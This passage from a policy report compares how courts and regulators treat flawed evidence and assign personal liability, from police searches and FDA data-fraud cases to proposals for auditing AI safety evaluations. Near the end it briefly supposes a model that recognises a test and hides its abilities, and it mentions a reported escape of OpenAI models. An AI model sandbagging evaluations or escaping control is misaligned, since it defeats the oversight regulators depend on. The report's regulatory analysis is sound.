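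Many of the officers had also done what most lawyers would then have advised. Refusing to excuse them would have overturned convictions because of a rule that did not exist when they acted. It is hard to protect those officers without also rewarding a department that stretches an old rule to cover something the rule's authors never considered.

### Were police too cautious to begin with?

Excusing mistakes would do more good if the fear of losing evidence had been stopping police from making lawful searches. Dripps looks for this overdeterrence by checking whether searches succeed far more often than the legal standard requires. The table adds his figures for street and roadblock stops to the earlier ones for warrants and cars.

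| Type of search or stop | What the law requires | How often it succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Search with a warrant | Probable cause and a judge's approval | 64% to 89% in most places studied |
| Search of a car in Maryland without a warrant or consent | Probable cause | 48%, or 10% without small amounts of marijuana |
| Street stop in New York | Reasonable suspicion, a lower standard | 10% led to an arrest or citation |
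| Frisk during a New York street stop | Reason to think the person may be dangerous | About 1% found a weapon |
| Roadblock in Indianapolis | Police stopped drivers without suspicion | 9% |

The New York figures come from more than 500,000 stops. Police who were too frightened to act on a reasonable suspicion would hardly have stopped nine people for every one they arrested or cited. The New York police had a success rate barely higher than that of the Indianapolis police, who stopped drivers at roadblocks without trying to pick out suspicious ones, though stops on foot and at roadblocks are not closely comparable. The figures for cars and street stops predate *Herring*, so these officers still risked losing evidence through ordinary carelessness.

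Police appear cautious only in searches with a warrant. Dripps attributes this to the time it takes to apply for a warrant rather than to exclusion, because *Leon* removed most of the risk of losing evidence and success rates did not change dramatically afterwards.

An average success rate could still hide some overdeterrence. An officer might make 90 hopeless searches and also skip ten good ones for fear that a judge would wrongly find them unlawful, and the average would show only the recklessness. Courts have also never defined "reasonable suspicion" as a numerical probability, so nobody can say exactly what success rate the law implies.

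In a study that Dripps summarises, Gould and Mastrofski had observers watch police in a medium-sized city and record 115 searches. Legal experts helped settle the doubtful cases, and 34 of the searches were judged unconstitutional. In 31 of those, police neither arrested nor cited the person, so no criminal court was likely to hear about the search. One city is too small a sample to generalise from, and experts can disagree about what is lawful, but the evidence gives little support to the idea that police needed more protection from the consequences of their mistakes.

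### Designing an excuse for honest error

Any authority that excuses honest mistakes must decide whose honesty matters. In *Herring*, the Court focused on an officer who had acted on what a colleague told him. If only the last person to act has to be innocent, an organisation can benefit from careless work as long as that person does not know about the carelessness. A better test would cover everyone working for the organisation that gains from the evidence. Justice Stephen Breyer proposed something close to this in his dissent. He would have continued to excuse errors by court staff, whom the police do not control, but not errors in the police's own records.

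Courts can also excuse an individual without excusing the institution. It would be unfair to discipline the officer who relied on a bad database to arrest Herring, but a court could still have excluded the evidence to give the police a reason to fix the database. The majority left room to exclude evidence when negligence is systemic, but a defendant usually sees only one error and would need access to police records to show that it was part of a pattern.

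As a compromise, Dripps suggests that judges exclude the evidence unless the police prove they have taken specific steps to prevent the same violation from happening again, such as retraining staff or disciplining an officer who broke the rules on purpose. Prosecutors would lose fewer cases, and departments would still have a reason to improve. Departments might offer only an afternoon of training, so judges would have to be willing to reject weak remedies.

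Who has to prove good faith may matter as much as how it is defined. A 1982 Utah law admitted unlawfully obtained evidence unless the defendant first showed that the violation was substantial, which could mean proving gross negligence or intent to harass. Utah's Supreme Court struck the law down in 1987, partly because *Leon* requires the state to prove that an exception applies. Putting the burden on the state is more sensible, since the police know what their officers were told and who checked the records. If the defendant had to prove bad faith, a department that kept poor records would be harder to catch.

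A court can excuse an officer's error and still rule that it was an error. If judges decide whether a search was lawful before they consider whether the officer acted in good faith, the first officer to make a reasonable mistake is protected and later officers have fair warning. This takes more work, and judges may be reluctant to settle a hard question when the answer will not change the result. But most courts in the sample of 147 cases did rule on the search first, so the extra work is evidently manageable.

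Tokson and Gentithes would also limit the excuse to laws and binding decisions that specifically address what the police did. The officers in *Davis* would still qualify, because the courts had approved exactly the kind of search they made, but police who relied on a 1986 law about electronic records to track mobile phones would not.

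## Would refusing to count flawed test results make developers test properly?

A regulator that refuses to count a flawed safety test loses very little useful evidence. For instance, a low score from a model whose refusals were left on is poor evidence that the model is safe, so ignoring it would improve the regulator's decision even if no developer tested more carefully as a result. A judge who excludes drugs found in an unlawful search, by contrast, gives up good evidence, because the drugs are real however the police found them.

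Rejecting flawed test results should also deter a developer more than excluding illegally obtained evidence deters the police, as long as the developer needs the results to get approval. Exclusion does little harm to the officer who made the search, and police often gain from a search even if they lose the evidence. A developer runs the test itself and loses sales if the regulator rejects the result. Apart from approval, it also gains little from a test it ran badly on purpose.

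The loss may still not fall on the people responsible. An engineer whose manager allows three days for a three-week test does not bear the loss from the delay that follows. But the company's managers can see what the delay costs the company and can change the schedule.

### Most developers need nobody's approval

The deterrent effect of refusing to count flawed test results depends on an approval gate, a point that a product cannot pass until an authority accepts the evidence for it. A company cannot sell a new medicine in the United States until the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) approves it, so rejected data mean no sales. An AI developer that could launch without approval would lose little if an official refused to count its tests.

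None of the American state laws described earlier makes a developer wait for an official to accept its test results. The EU's AI Act does not require permission either, although the Commission can keep a model off the market in urgent cases. In the United States, showing models to the government before release is officially voluntary. China comes closest to requiring approval. Since August 2023, companies offering the public a generative AI service that could sway public opinion have had to assess its security and register it, and in practice they wait for registration before launching. However, the assessment is mostly about forbidden content and much less about abilities such as weapons knowledge.

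*Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (Belfield, 2024) proposed that regulators use independent tests to decide whether to authorise the release of the most capable models. If the tests did not show that a model was acceptably safe, regulators could demand more tests, stronger safeguards or further training. This requirement would not have prevented the Hugging Face breach, which happened before any release.

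Without a gate, an authority could still treat a flawed test as one that never took place. Under federal regulations in the eCFR, if a chemical company breaks the US Environmental Protection Agency's laboratory rules during certain required tests, the agency may decide that the company has not done the test and order another. California's attorney general could similarly argue that a developer whose framework promises a thorough biology test breaks that promise by running a careless one. But the fine might be less than the developer gained by launching early.

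### Why bad news should still count

If regulators ignored every flawed test, a developer whose model got an alarmingly high score on a careless test could point out the flaw and have the score thrown out. The developer's best strategy would then be to put a small defect in every test and reveal it only when the result was bad.

The rule therefore has to stop developers from using a flawed test to show that a model is safe, while still letting regulators use it to show that the model is dangerous. The EPA may already refuse to rely on a non-compliant study as proof that a chemical is harmless and still rely on it as proof of harm, and the company must submit any required results either way. Similarly, according to the eCFR's *Actions upon disqualification*, a company may still have to give the FDA a study that the agency will not count in its favour.

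The EPA also has a one-way rule for unethical pesticide experiments on people. According to FindLaw's *Criteria and procedure for decisions to protect public health*, the agency may use such research only if it is crucial to justifying a stricter restriction. The EPA's example was a tighter limit to protect children from unsafe exposure. An unethical experiment can still be accurate, so this rule is more like the ban on unlawfully seized drugs than the laboratory rules are.

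The asymmetry also makes scientific sense for tests of ability. A model that answers 70% of the questions correctly under poor conditions could probably do at least as well under good ones. A careless test therefore shows the minimum a model can do but gives little evidence of the maximum. Some flaws inflate the score, such as when the model saw the questions during training, so the developer should be able to rebut a high score by running a better test, which it has a strong incentive to do.

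| Quality of the test | Result suggests the model is safe | Result suggests the model is dangerous |
|---|---|---|
| Sound | Counts | Counts |
| Flawed | Does not count | Counts until a sound test contradicts it |

Even a carelessly run test carries some information, so a regulator that knew how careless it was should give the result less weight instead of none. But developers usually know this much better than the regulator, and partial credit would encourage them to submit several low-effort tests in place of one good one.

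### What the FDA does with data it cannot trust

Drug regulation is the closest working system. Investigations that began in 1988 found that four FDA employees had taken illegal payments from generic drug makers and that eleven companies had falsified data in their applications. The agency responded with its Application Integrity Policy, published as *Fraud, Untrue Statements of Material Facts, Bribery, and Illegal Gratuities; Final Policy* (1991).

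When a company's conduct raises a significant question about its data, the FDA ordinarily stops the scientific review of the affected applications until it has checked whether the data are valid. If it finds that fraud has made them unreliable, it normally refuses the application, or begins to withdraw approval if the drug is already on sale. To seek approval again, the company has to file a new application that identifies the false parts of the old one, and its chief executive or another top official has to certify that the new one is accurate.

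The FDA also expects the company to remove everyone involved from FDA-regulated work, bring in outside consultants to look for further wrongdoing, and carry out a plan to prevent a repeat. The agency then inspects the company again.

Drug companies wanted the policy to cover only deliberate fraud. The FDA refused, because sloppiness can also make data unreliable, but it let its staff handle isolated clerical errors case by case. Companies also wanted the FDA to check only the applications directly tied to the wrongdoing. The FDA replied that when it had found fraud or discrepancies in one application, it had usually found them in others from the same firm. It agreed to check fewer applications where one employee was wholly responsible and could have affected only a few. It also reserved the right to keep reviewing important treatments, such as AIDS drugs, while it checked the data.

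### Ranbaxy

Ranbaxy, an Indian maker of generic drugs, backdated tests and submitted data for samples that did not exist, according to the Department of Justice's *U.S. Files Consent Decree for Permanent Injunction Against Pharmaceutical Ranbaxy Laboratories*. The FDA sent warning letters about Ranbaxy's factory at Paonta Sahib in 2006 and 2008. In February 2009 the agency applied the Application Integrity Policy to the site, as Karst (2009) reported in *Ranbaxy's Manufacturing Woes Deepen; FDA Invokes AIP Against Paonta Sahib Facility*. It stopped its normal review of every application that contained data from Paonta Sahib, including any that Ranbaxy filed later.

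Almost three years later, Ranbaxy agreed to a settlement with the force of a court order, which also covered a second factory. It had to have an outside expert audit its applications and withdraw those containing false data. It could ask the FDA to clear an application if the expert certified that the suspect data were trivial or irrelevant to approval (*Ranbaxy consent decree agreement*, 2012). By August 2012 it had withdrawn 27 generic applications (Gaffney, *Citing Consent Decree, Ranbaxy Withdraws Dozens of Generic Drug Registrations*, 2012). If it still wanted approval for those drugs, it had to submit new applications. The following year it agreed to pay $150 million in criminal penalties and $350 million to settle civil claims (Department of Justice, *Generic Drug Manufacturer Ranbaxy Pleads Guilty and Agrees to pay $500 Million*, 2013).

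Ranbaxy's conduct does not seem to have changed much after the FDA began rejecting its data. Five years later, in January 2014, inspectors found that staff at another of its factories, in Toansa, had retested failing materials until they got acceptable results and had not reported the failures (BioPharm International, *FDA Prohibits Another Ranbaxy Facility from Producing Drugs for US Market*, 2014). European inspectors, however, found no serious problems at the plant (Gaffney, *As EMA Gives Ranbaxy Facility Banned by FDA the All-Clear*, 2014). But in 2023 the FDA was still writing to Ranbaxy's buyer, Sun Pharma, about non-compliance at a fourth factory, in Mohali (FDA, *Regulatory Actions Against Ranbaxy and Sun Pharma*).

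The FDA's 2009 action targeted data from one factory, so staff elsewhere may have felt they had less to lose. Ranbaxy's record also cannot show whether other drug companies became more careful. That effect could matter, because much of the benefit of fining paper mills came from changes at mills that were not fined.

### When a contractor spoils the data

Drug companies often pay laboratories to test whether a generic acts the same way in the body as the original. Cetero Research, which did this work in Houston, paid its chemists by the number of tests they completed in a day, and some falsified records to fit more in, according to *FDA Lets Drugs Approved on Fraudulent Research Stay on the Market*, a ProPublica investigation reprinted in Scientific American. An employee contacted the FDA in June 2009. In July 2011, the agency announced that five years of the laboratory's studies might be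 unreliable. About 100 drugs on sale in the United States had relied on them, at least in part.

According to its *Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies*, the FDA eventually treated the studies differently depending on their date. Drug companies had to repeat those from April 2005 to February 2008, or reanalyse the stored samples if they were still usable. They could keep studies from the next 18 months if an independent auditor checked all of Cetero's work on them. The FDA accepted later studies as they stood.

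Cetero's customers therefore had to repeat tests that Cetero had spoiled. Banner Pharmacaps, which made ibuprofen capsules, learned of the problem in August 2011 and had another laboratory redo the tests by January 2012. Others took much longer. A year after the FDA reached its final agreement with Cetero in April 2012, it had received new submissions for only 53 drugs and had finished reviewing 21. It withdrew none of the drugs, while its European counterpart withdrew seven. ProPublica later found that the FDA had approved another drug tested at Cetero's laboratory after citing the laboratory for falsifying data.

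It is hard to tell whether the rejection changed how Cetero tested. The company ordered staff to stop one kind of misconduct in September 2009, well before the FDA rejected anything, but inspectors still found problems in December 2010. Cetero filed for bankruptcy in 2012 and closed the Houston laboratory that October.

The European Medicines Agency (EMA) acted faster against Synapse Labs, a contractor in Pune, India. EMA's *Synapse* (2024) says an inspection had found irregular study data and poor record-keeping. *CHMP confirms Suspension of Marketing Authorizations with Studies of Synapse Labs* reports that regulators examined more than 400 medicines Synapse had tested. Most had no other adequate evidence that they matched the original drug, so the EMA recommended suspending them until the companies supplied new data. The review began in July 2023, and the European Commission made the decision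 binding in May 2024. National authorities could postpone the suspension of critical medicines for up to two years, but the companies had to supply the new data within one year. The decision dealt with the medicines, so it cannot show whether Synapse improved its testing.

In both cases, regulators had no evidence that the medicines had harmed anyone, and many of the companies that had to repeat the studies had probably done nothing wrong. The FDA considers what a company "knew or should have known" about a contractor's false data when deciding how widely to check, but an innocent company still cannot rely on the data. This is harsh, but it gives companies a reason to inspect a laboratory before hiring it.

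Contractors have continued to get caught. Faegre Drinker (2025) reports that staff at Raptim Research, another Indian laboratory, recorded results from one skin donor as if they came from a different donor in another study. RAPS's *FDA uncovers significant data integrity concerns* reports that the FDA told drug companies to repeat Raptim's studies elsewhere. The threat of rejection has not ended bad testing. It may or may not have made bad testing rarer, because a growing list of cases could mean either worse laboratories or better inspectors.

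The medicines cases show that regulators find it much easier to reject data before a product goes on sale. Janet Woodcock, who ran the FDA's drug centre, defended leaving the Cetero drugs on the market by pointing to the downsides of withdrawing them and alarming the public. A regulator would probably hesitate in the same way to withdraw an AI model with millions of customers. The FDA found a milder remedy for drugs tested by Semler, another contractor. Its *Notification to Pharmaceutical Companies* on Semler describes how the agency left the drugs approved but downgraded the rating that marks a generic as interchangeable with the original.

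### A rule for AI evaluations

A workable rule would require the developer to file a plan before testing, stating which version of the model it will test, which tools the model will have, how long testers will work and what score would count as dangerous. After testing, the developer would submit every result, with a signed statement confirming that it followed the plan or listing each departure. The EPA requires a similar statement with chemical tests.

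Test results should be excluded if a defect could have made the model look materially safer than it is. Leaving refusals on, halving the testing time or omitting unfavourable runs would all justify exclusion, whatever the motive, but a missing signature would not.

The regulator that relies on the results should decide whether to count them, with technical staff who can rerun part of the test. An outside evaluator should not rule on its own work. The regulator would first need a reasonable basis for its doubts, a requirement the FDA accepts for itself. The developer would then have to prove that the test was reliable, since it holds the logs and knows who changed what. It should be able to answer the regulator's objections before a final refusal and appeal to a court afterwards.

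When a regulator finds a defect in one test, it should ask what else the cause could have affected rather than automatically reject the whole submission. If an engineer mistyped a setting in one biology test, only that test is in doubt. If the developer used the same faulty software to score its biology, hacking and deception tests, all three are in doubt. If managers deliberately hid a bad result, the regulator has reason to pause its review of the whole submission until an outsider has checked it, because people who hid one result may have hidden others.

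The right fix depends on what the developer kept. Cetero's customers could reanalyse old blood samples if these had not degraded, and an AI developer can rescore saved answers if only the scoring was wrong. But a test with refusals left on has to be run again, because no one can tell from a saved refusal what the model would have answered. The developer must also report every attempt. Otherwise it could keep testing until it got a result it liked, as the staff at Toansa did.

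Honest mistakes need different treatment here than in policing. An engineer's honest mistake can make a test score meaningless, so the regulator should still refuse to count the score. But the developer should face no other consequences, such as fines or a wider investigation. A developer that carefully ran the best available test has not made a mistake, even if the test missed something, and its result should count until a better method exists.

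### A test with the refusals left on

A hypothetical developer asks its model 200 questions about growing and handling dangerous viruses. Its safety framework requires stricter safeguards if the model scores 60%. The developer promised in its plan to test a version of the model without refusals, but it leaves the refusals on and allows one attempt per question. The model declines 130 questions and answers 44 of the other 70 correctly. The developer reports a score of 22% and asks for approval.

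According to the logs, the model correctly answered 63% of the questions it attempted. Those may have been the easier ones, so this does not prove that it has passed the threshold, but it gives the regulator good reason to doubt the 22%. The developer cannot prove that the test was reliable, so the regulator refuses to count it. Until there is a better test, the regulator treats the model as if it had reached 60%. The developer can launch with the stricter safeguards or wait.

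It then reruns the test without refusals and with several attempts per question. If the model scores 35%, the result counts in the developer's favour, and the developer has lost a few weeks. If it scores 68%, the stricter safeguards stay. If an engineer forgot to change a setting, there would be no further consequences. If messages show that managers chose the set-up to get a low score, the regulator would suspend the whole submission and examine every other test those managers supervised.

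Whether this would deter the managers depends on how often the regulator catches such tests. Suppose the shortcut saves two weeks, and rejection costs those two weeks plus four more. Using the earlier formula for a remedy that takes back the gain, the chance p of rejection has to satisfy:

p > 2/(2 + 4), or about 33%

Patrick Stone, the FDA investigator in the Cetero case, told ProPublica that inspectors looked at perhaps 5% of studies "if we're lucky" and sometimes only 1%. At 5%, rejection would have to cause 38 extra weeks of delay to deter the same shortcut. An AI regulator could check a much larger share, because drug companies run thousands of these studies a year and only a few companies train frontier models. It could probably read every submission and rerun a sample of the tests.

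### Would developers hide their mistakes?

A developer that expects to lose its results may conceal a defect instead of reporting it. One commenter on the FDA's policy pointed out in 1991 that a company had no reason to come forward if it thought discovery was unlikely. The FDA agreed that incentives for disclosure mattered but left them to its policy on other penalties.

Cetero Research (2011) complained that it had reported its own problem and still faced sweeping action. It may have had little choice but to report, since its employee had gone to the FDA only days earlier. But its lawyer later called the FDA's letter a "death sentence", and another laboratory could easily conclude that it should keep quiet about its own problems.

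Developers should lose much less by disclosing a defect than by being caught hiding it. A developer that reports a defect before anyone asks should only have to repeat the test, and should keep its place in the queue for review. A developer caught concealing one should lose its place and have its whole submission checked, in addition to any fine for misleading the regulator. If disclosure delays a developer by three weeks and a failed cover-up delays it by 30, hiding the defect reduces the expected delay only when the chance of discovery is below 10%.

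A lack of recorded failures can also suggest concealment. Stone recalled that other laboratories gave him piles of paper about failed tests and corrections, while Cetero's records were suspiciously clean. A regulator should expect a large AI evaluation to include crashed runs and discarded attempts, and should examine a developer that reports none more closely.

### Testing without an agreed standard

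Drug regulators can compare a laboratory's work with detailed rules that have existed for decades, but AI has no equivalent. Brundage and colleagues say that even the standards for how companies should work with outside assessors are at an early stage, and that developers can strongly influence the timing, scope and publication of those assessments. A regulator that rejected a test merely because its own experts preferred another method would punish developers for honest disagreement, and developers could not know in advance what would pass.

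But much of the EPA's laboratory rulebook does not depend on agreement about the science. It requires a signed protocol, complete raw data and a quality team independent of the person running the study. AI developers could follow the same practices today. A regulator could add a few requirements that fit any test of dangerous ability, such as testing a version of the model that does not refuse requests and reporting the number of attempts. Beyond that, it would hold each developer to its own plan.

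Developers would then be tempted to file weak plans, just as California's law tempts them to write weak frameworks. The regulator therefore needs to see the plan before testing starts and be able to say it is too weak to support approval. The FDA did something similar after Cetero, when it gave auditors a plan they had to follow. Reviewing plans early is also fairer to developers, who would learn about an objection before spending weeks on the test.

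Even a good test plan would not catch a model that recognises the test and hides what it can do. A developer could follow every step, report the result truthfully and still be wrong. The regulator should count that result, but approve the model only on condition that the developer retests it when someone finds a way to detect the deception.

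## Does personal liability make executives and staff more careful?

A fine on the company may never affect the product chief who shortened a safety test to earn a launch bonus. Under personal liability, executives or staff who make such decisions can lose their own money, careers or freedom.

There is little good evidence that personal liability makes people more careful, though the threat ought to be powerful. Employers and insurers often pay on the individual's behalf, and prosecutors find it easier to convict engineers and middle managers than chief executives. When American executives had to start personally certifying their companies' accounts, they seem to have manipulated the accounts less but found other ways to make their profits look better.

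### From false statements to bans

The narrowest form of personal liability covers only a person's own lies. American law makes it a crime to knowingly mislead a federal agency about something important. An employee who told an agency that a three-day test had taken three weeks could go to prison, but an executive who never asked how long the test took would not be liable.

Executives who must certify a report find it harder to avoid asking whether it is accurate. After the accounting frauds at Enron and WorldCom, Congress passed the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002. It requires a public company's chief executive and finance chief to sign each annual and quarterly report, vouching for its accuracy and for the company's internal controls. An executive who knowingly signs a false certificate can get up to 10 years in prison, or up to 20 if the act was wilful.

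The Park doctrine goes further, because prosecutors don't have to prove that the executive knew about the violation. John Park ran Acme Markets, a supermarket chain with about 36,000 employees. The FDA wrote to him about rodents in one Acme warehouse, then found them in another, and found them there again after he left the problem to subordinates. In 1975 the Supreme Court upheld his conviction because he had the authority to prevent or correct the violation and didn't do so. Slabe (2026) notes in *Make AI Companies Criminally Liable for Preventable Harm* that an officer can escape conviction by showing he was powerless to prevent the violation.

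Park's fine was only $250, but later defendants have received harsher sentences. Two egg producers, a father and son, each received three months in prison after a salmonella outbreak in 2010, although prosecutors did not show that the men knew the eggs were contaminated.

Finally, a company or regulator can take back an executive's pay or ban the executive from the industry. To meet sales targets, staff at the bank Wells Fargo opened millions of accounts without customers' permission. The board took back about $69 million in pay from the chief executive, John Stumpf, and a regulator later fined him $17.5 million and banned him from banking. By then the bank had fired about 5,300 employees, most of them junior.

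### Who ends up paying?

Shareholders pay a company's fines, so the company can treat them as a cost of doing business, but an executive cannot treat prison or the end of a career that way. Even a modest personal fine may outweigh a bonus if the executive actually pays it.

Suppose an executive earns a $2 million bonus by launching on time with a shortened test, and has a 25% chance of a $10 million personal fine. The expected loss is $2.5 million, so the shortcut is a bad bet. Now suppose the employer or an insurer pays a share r of the fine. The threat deters the executive only when:

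p(1 − r)S > B

Here p is the chance of the fine, S is its size and B is the bonus. If the employer pays 90% of the fine, the executive's expected loss falls to $250,000. Even if the fine were certain, the executive would pay only $1 million, half the bonus.

Because of this kind of reimbursement, called indemnification, American police officers pay almost nothing when they are sued. For *Police Indemnification*, Schwartz (2014) asked 140 police agencies, 70 of the largest and 70 smaller ones, who had paid when people won civil rights cases against officers between 2006 and 2011. The 44 large and 37 smaller agencies that answered employed about a fifth of the country's officers. In the large agencies, officers contributed in roughly 38 of about 9,225 cases (0.41%) and paid 0.02% of the more than $730 million that plaintiffs received. Officers in the smaller agencies paid nothing.

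Governments paid even where a law or policy prohibited it, and even for officers they had fired or prosecuted. Schwartz also found that some city lawyers negotiated smaller settlements by threatening to leave the officer to pay, and that the city then paid anyway.

The agencies that did not answer would have to be very different from those that did to change the result. The study measured payments, so it cannot show whether officers would behave better if they had to pay. Its result still weakens the case for Oaks's proposal to replace the exclusionary rule with a better right to sue, at least as a way to deter individual officers.

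Companies can protect their executives in much the same way. Delaware, where OpenAI's main companies are incorporated, lets a company reimburse executives who acted in good faith and reasonably believed they were serving its interests. It also lets the company insure them when it could not reimburse them. In 2021, Volkswagen settled its claims against former executives over its emissions scandal. Insurers agreed to pay about €270 million, and the former chief executive, Martin Winterkorn, agreed to pay about €11 million. Shareholders have since challenged the deal in court.

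Regulators can forbid these payments. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority bars firms from paying the fines it imposes on their staff. The US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) requires listed companies to recover executives' bonuses that were based on incorrect accounts, and bars the companies from reimbursing or insuring the executives for the loss. Schwartz's findings suggest that such bans need someone to enforce them. A company can also get around a ban by quietly raising an executive's salary.

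### What signatures changed in company accounts

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 offers the longest record of executive certification. The accounting researchers Daniel Cohen, Aiyesha Dey and Thomas Lys found in 2008 that companies had increasingly manipulated their profits through accounting estimates until the act passed, and did this much less afterward. But companies then relied more on business decisions to reach their profit targets, such as cutting research spending or offering discounts to bring sales forward. Those decisions are harder for an auditor to challenge and can do the company more harm.

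In a 2015 study, Lilian Chan and colleagues found a similar shift at companies that had voluntarily adopted rules for taking back executives' pay. An AI executive might respond to a certificate in the same way. If the certificate says that every promised test took place, the executive will make sure that each test happens, but may still give the testers too little time to draw out what the model can do.

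It is hard to tell how much of the change after 2002 came from the signatures, because the same Act created a new regulator for auditors and required companies to test their internal controls, and the collapse of Enron had caused widespread alarm. In August 2002, the SEC also made the heads of the largest companies swear that their past accounts were accurate. One study found no difference in how investors reacted to companies that certified and companies that did not, while another found that the shares of certifying banks rose slightly. Both studies measure what investors believed, which may not match what executives did.

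John Coates and Suraj Srinivasan reviewed more than 120 studies in 2014 and reported surveys in which people who work with the Act tended to credit it with better financial reporting. They agreed that reporting seemed to have improved but thought the evidence that the Act caused the improvement was weak.

An executive who signs a false certification can still be acquitted. Richard Scrushy, who ran the hospital company HealthSouth during a fraud of about $2.7 billion, was the first chief executive charged with false certification. Five of his former finance chiefs pleaded guilty and testified against him, but he said they had deceived him, and in 2005 a jury acquitted him on every count.

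### Britain's Senior Managers Regime

After the 2008 financial crisis, British regulators struggled to penalise top bankers because committees had made the important decisions and no individual had been responsible for them. The Senior Managers Regime, which began with banks in March 2016, requires a written statement of what each senior manager is responsible for. If the bank breaks a rule in that area, regulators can penalise the manager for failing to take reasonable steps to prevent it. Parliament had planned to make managers prove that they had taken such steps, but the government put the burden back on regulators before the regime started.

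The bank TSB's computer migration in April 2018 resembles a rushed AI launch. TSB moved its customers to a new system that was not ready, and up to 1.9 million people lost access to their accounts. Regulators fined the bank £48.65 million and its chief information officer, Carlos Abarca, £81,620, because he had relied on a supplier's assurances of readiness without checking them well enough. Had his duties not been set out in writing, he could more easily have argued that checking the supplier was somebody else's job.

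The evidence that the regime changed behaviour is mostly opinion. In a 2020 evaluation by the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises the banks, about 95% of the firms surveyed said the regime was having a positive effect on how individuals behaved. But firms have reason to give their supervisor favourable answers, and the survey did not count breaches before and after 2016. Even a fall in breaches would be hard to attribute to the regime, because Britain was changing bankers' pay and capital rules at around the same time.

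The regime has clearly made companies write down who is responsible for what. This helps investigators know whom to question, whether or not the regime makes bankers more careful. However, regulators have penalised few senior managers under it, and in July 2025 the government proposed halving its administrative burden.

### Whom prosecutors charge

Volkswagen sold about 11 million diesel cars with software that recognised an emissions test and reduced pollution only while the test was running. Researchers who measured the cars' emissions on the road helped expose the cheating. The company pleaded guilty in the United States in 2017, and two employees went to prison there. James Liang, an engineer who helped develop the software, got 40 months. Oliver Schmidt, who ran the company's environmental office in Michigan and misled regulators, got seven years.

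The American police could arrest both men. Prosecutors also charged Winterkorn in 2018, but he was in Germany, which does not extradite its citizens to the United States. His German trial opened in September 2024, nine years after the scandal broke, and soon stopped because of his health. He denies wrongdoing. Rupert Stadler, the former head of Volkswagen's Audi brand, confessed in 2023 as part of a deal and received a suspended sentence and a fine of €1.1 million. In 2025 a German court convicted four more former managers and engineers and sent two of them to prison.

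Prosecutors eventually reached senior people, but an executive deciding in 2006 whether to tolerate the software would have had little reason to fear a suspended sentence 17 years later. Liang and Schmidt were easier to convict partly because their own work and words tied them to the deception, while a chief executive may only have set an impossible target and made it clear that excuses were unwelcome.

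Boeing's case shows how difficult it can be to convict even someone who dealt with the regulator directly. Two 737 MAX crashes killed 346 people in 2018 and 2019. Prosecutors charged one individual, Mark Forkner, Boeing's former chief technical pilot for the aircraft, and failed to convict him. They accused him of hiding a change to the flight-control software from regulators so that airlines could avoid expensive pilot training. In 2016, he had written to a colleague that he "basically lied to the regulators (unknowingly)".

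The last word of that message supported Forkner's defence. His lawyers argued that Boeing's engineers had not told him how far they had expanded the software, and that the government wanted a scapegoat. In March 2022 the jury acquitted him in less than two hours. If his lawyers were right, Forkner dealt with the officials without knowing enough to lie to them, and the engineers who knew about the change had no dealings with those officials.

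Boeing agreed to pay $2.5 billion to resolve a criminal charge. Its former chief executive, Dennis Muilenburg, paid $1 million to settle the SEC's claim that he had misled investors about the safety of the 737 MAX. He neither admitted nor denied the claim. He had left the company with about $62 million in shares and pension benefits.

Knowledge could be just as scattered at an AI developer. An evaluator may know that the model was tested with its refusals left on, a manager may know only the score, and the executive who approves the launch may see only a green box on a slide. A law that requires proof of a deliberate lie would be hard to use against any of them. The Park doctrine avoids that problem, but it could also convict an executive who had good reason to trust the slide.

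### AI laws mostly stop at the company

The penalties in the main American frontier AI laws apply to developers, according to Gluck's *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*. California's law defines a developer as a "person", but that includes companies, and an individual is unlikely to train a frontier model and earn more than $500 million a year. New York will require large developers to name three points of contact for officials, but the Act does not make those people accountable for the tests. The EU's fines likewise apply to the model's provider.

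California's SB 1047, which was vetoed, would have required a developer's chief technology officer, or someone more senior, to sign an annual statement of compliance. An earlier version of the bill would have treated a false statement as perjury, but legislators removed that penalty after industry objections.

In its November lawsuit over the Hugging Face breach, the California Attorney General sued two OpenAI entities and "Does 1-100". Lawyers in California use such placeholders for defendants they may identify later, so the state could still add individuals. For now, the state mainly seeks changes at the company. Boone (2026), in *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack*, reports that OpenAI called the escape of its models a challenge that every major laboratory has identified and objected to being singled out. An individual defendant could make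 the same argument more strongly because hundreds of people may have worked on the system that failed.

In June 2026 Florida sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, accusing them of marketing ChatGPT while concealing serious risks, and the state's attorney general said the company had suppressed internal safety warnings (Associated Press, 2026). The Florida Attorney General's *Complaint* (2026) alleges that Altman "personally directed the design, development, safety policies, and deployment" of ChatGPT, chose which features to approve and benefited from those decisions.

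The suit is mainly about harm to users, including suicides and violence, but the same theory could apply to an executive who ordered a shorter safety test. Florida will need evidence of particular decisions, not just that Altman was in charge and grew richer, which is true of nearly every chief executive. Altman may also dispute whether a Florida court has jurisdiction over him, as two founders of another AI company did in an earlier chatbot case (Mealey's, 2025, *Individual Defendants Push Jurisdiction Flaws In AI Product Liability Suit*).

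Florida is also conducting a criminal investigation of OpenAI and is examining what executives knew and intended (FOX 13 News, *Florida AG proposes criminal penalties for AI companies over chatbot crimes*). The state's attorney general has proposed a new law, but its penalties, such as fines, restitution and court-ordered monitoring, could be imposed on a company (The Capitolist, *Uthmeier Pushes Legislation on Corporate Liability for AI-Assisted Crimes*, 2026). In Congress, Senators Josh Hawley and Chris Murphy have introduced a bill to make the developers and operators of AI agents criminally and civilly liable for hacking (Graham, *AI firms should be held liable for their models' actions, lawmakers say*, 2026).

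The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a bill introduced in July 2026, contains the clearest threat of prison for individuals. It would let the Commerce Secretary suspend a model that posed an imminent catastrophic risk. Anyone who wilfully broke a suspension order, or directed someone else to break it, could face up to 10 years in prison and a fine of $1 million per violation. For ordinary failures in testing and reporting, the company would face penalties of up to $1 million per violation per day, but the executives responsible would face no separate penalty. An executive who hid a bad test result would therefore risk prison only under other laws, such as the general ban on misleading federal agencies.

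The bill also requires certification from the wrong people. The lead outside assessor would have to certify that the assessment was accurate and left out nothing important, but no executive at the developer would have to certify the company's own test results. Executives know more about those tests than the assessor does and gain far more from the launch.

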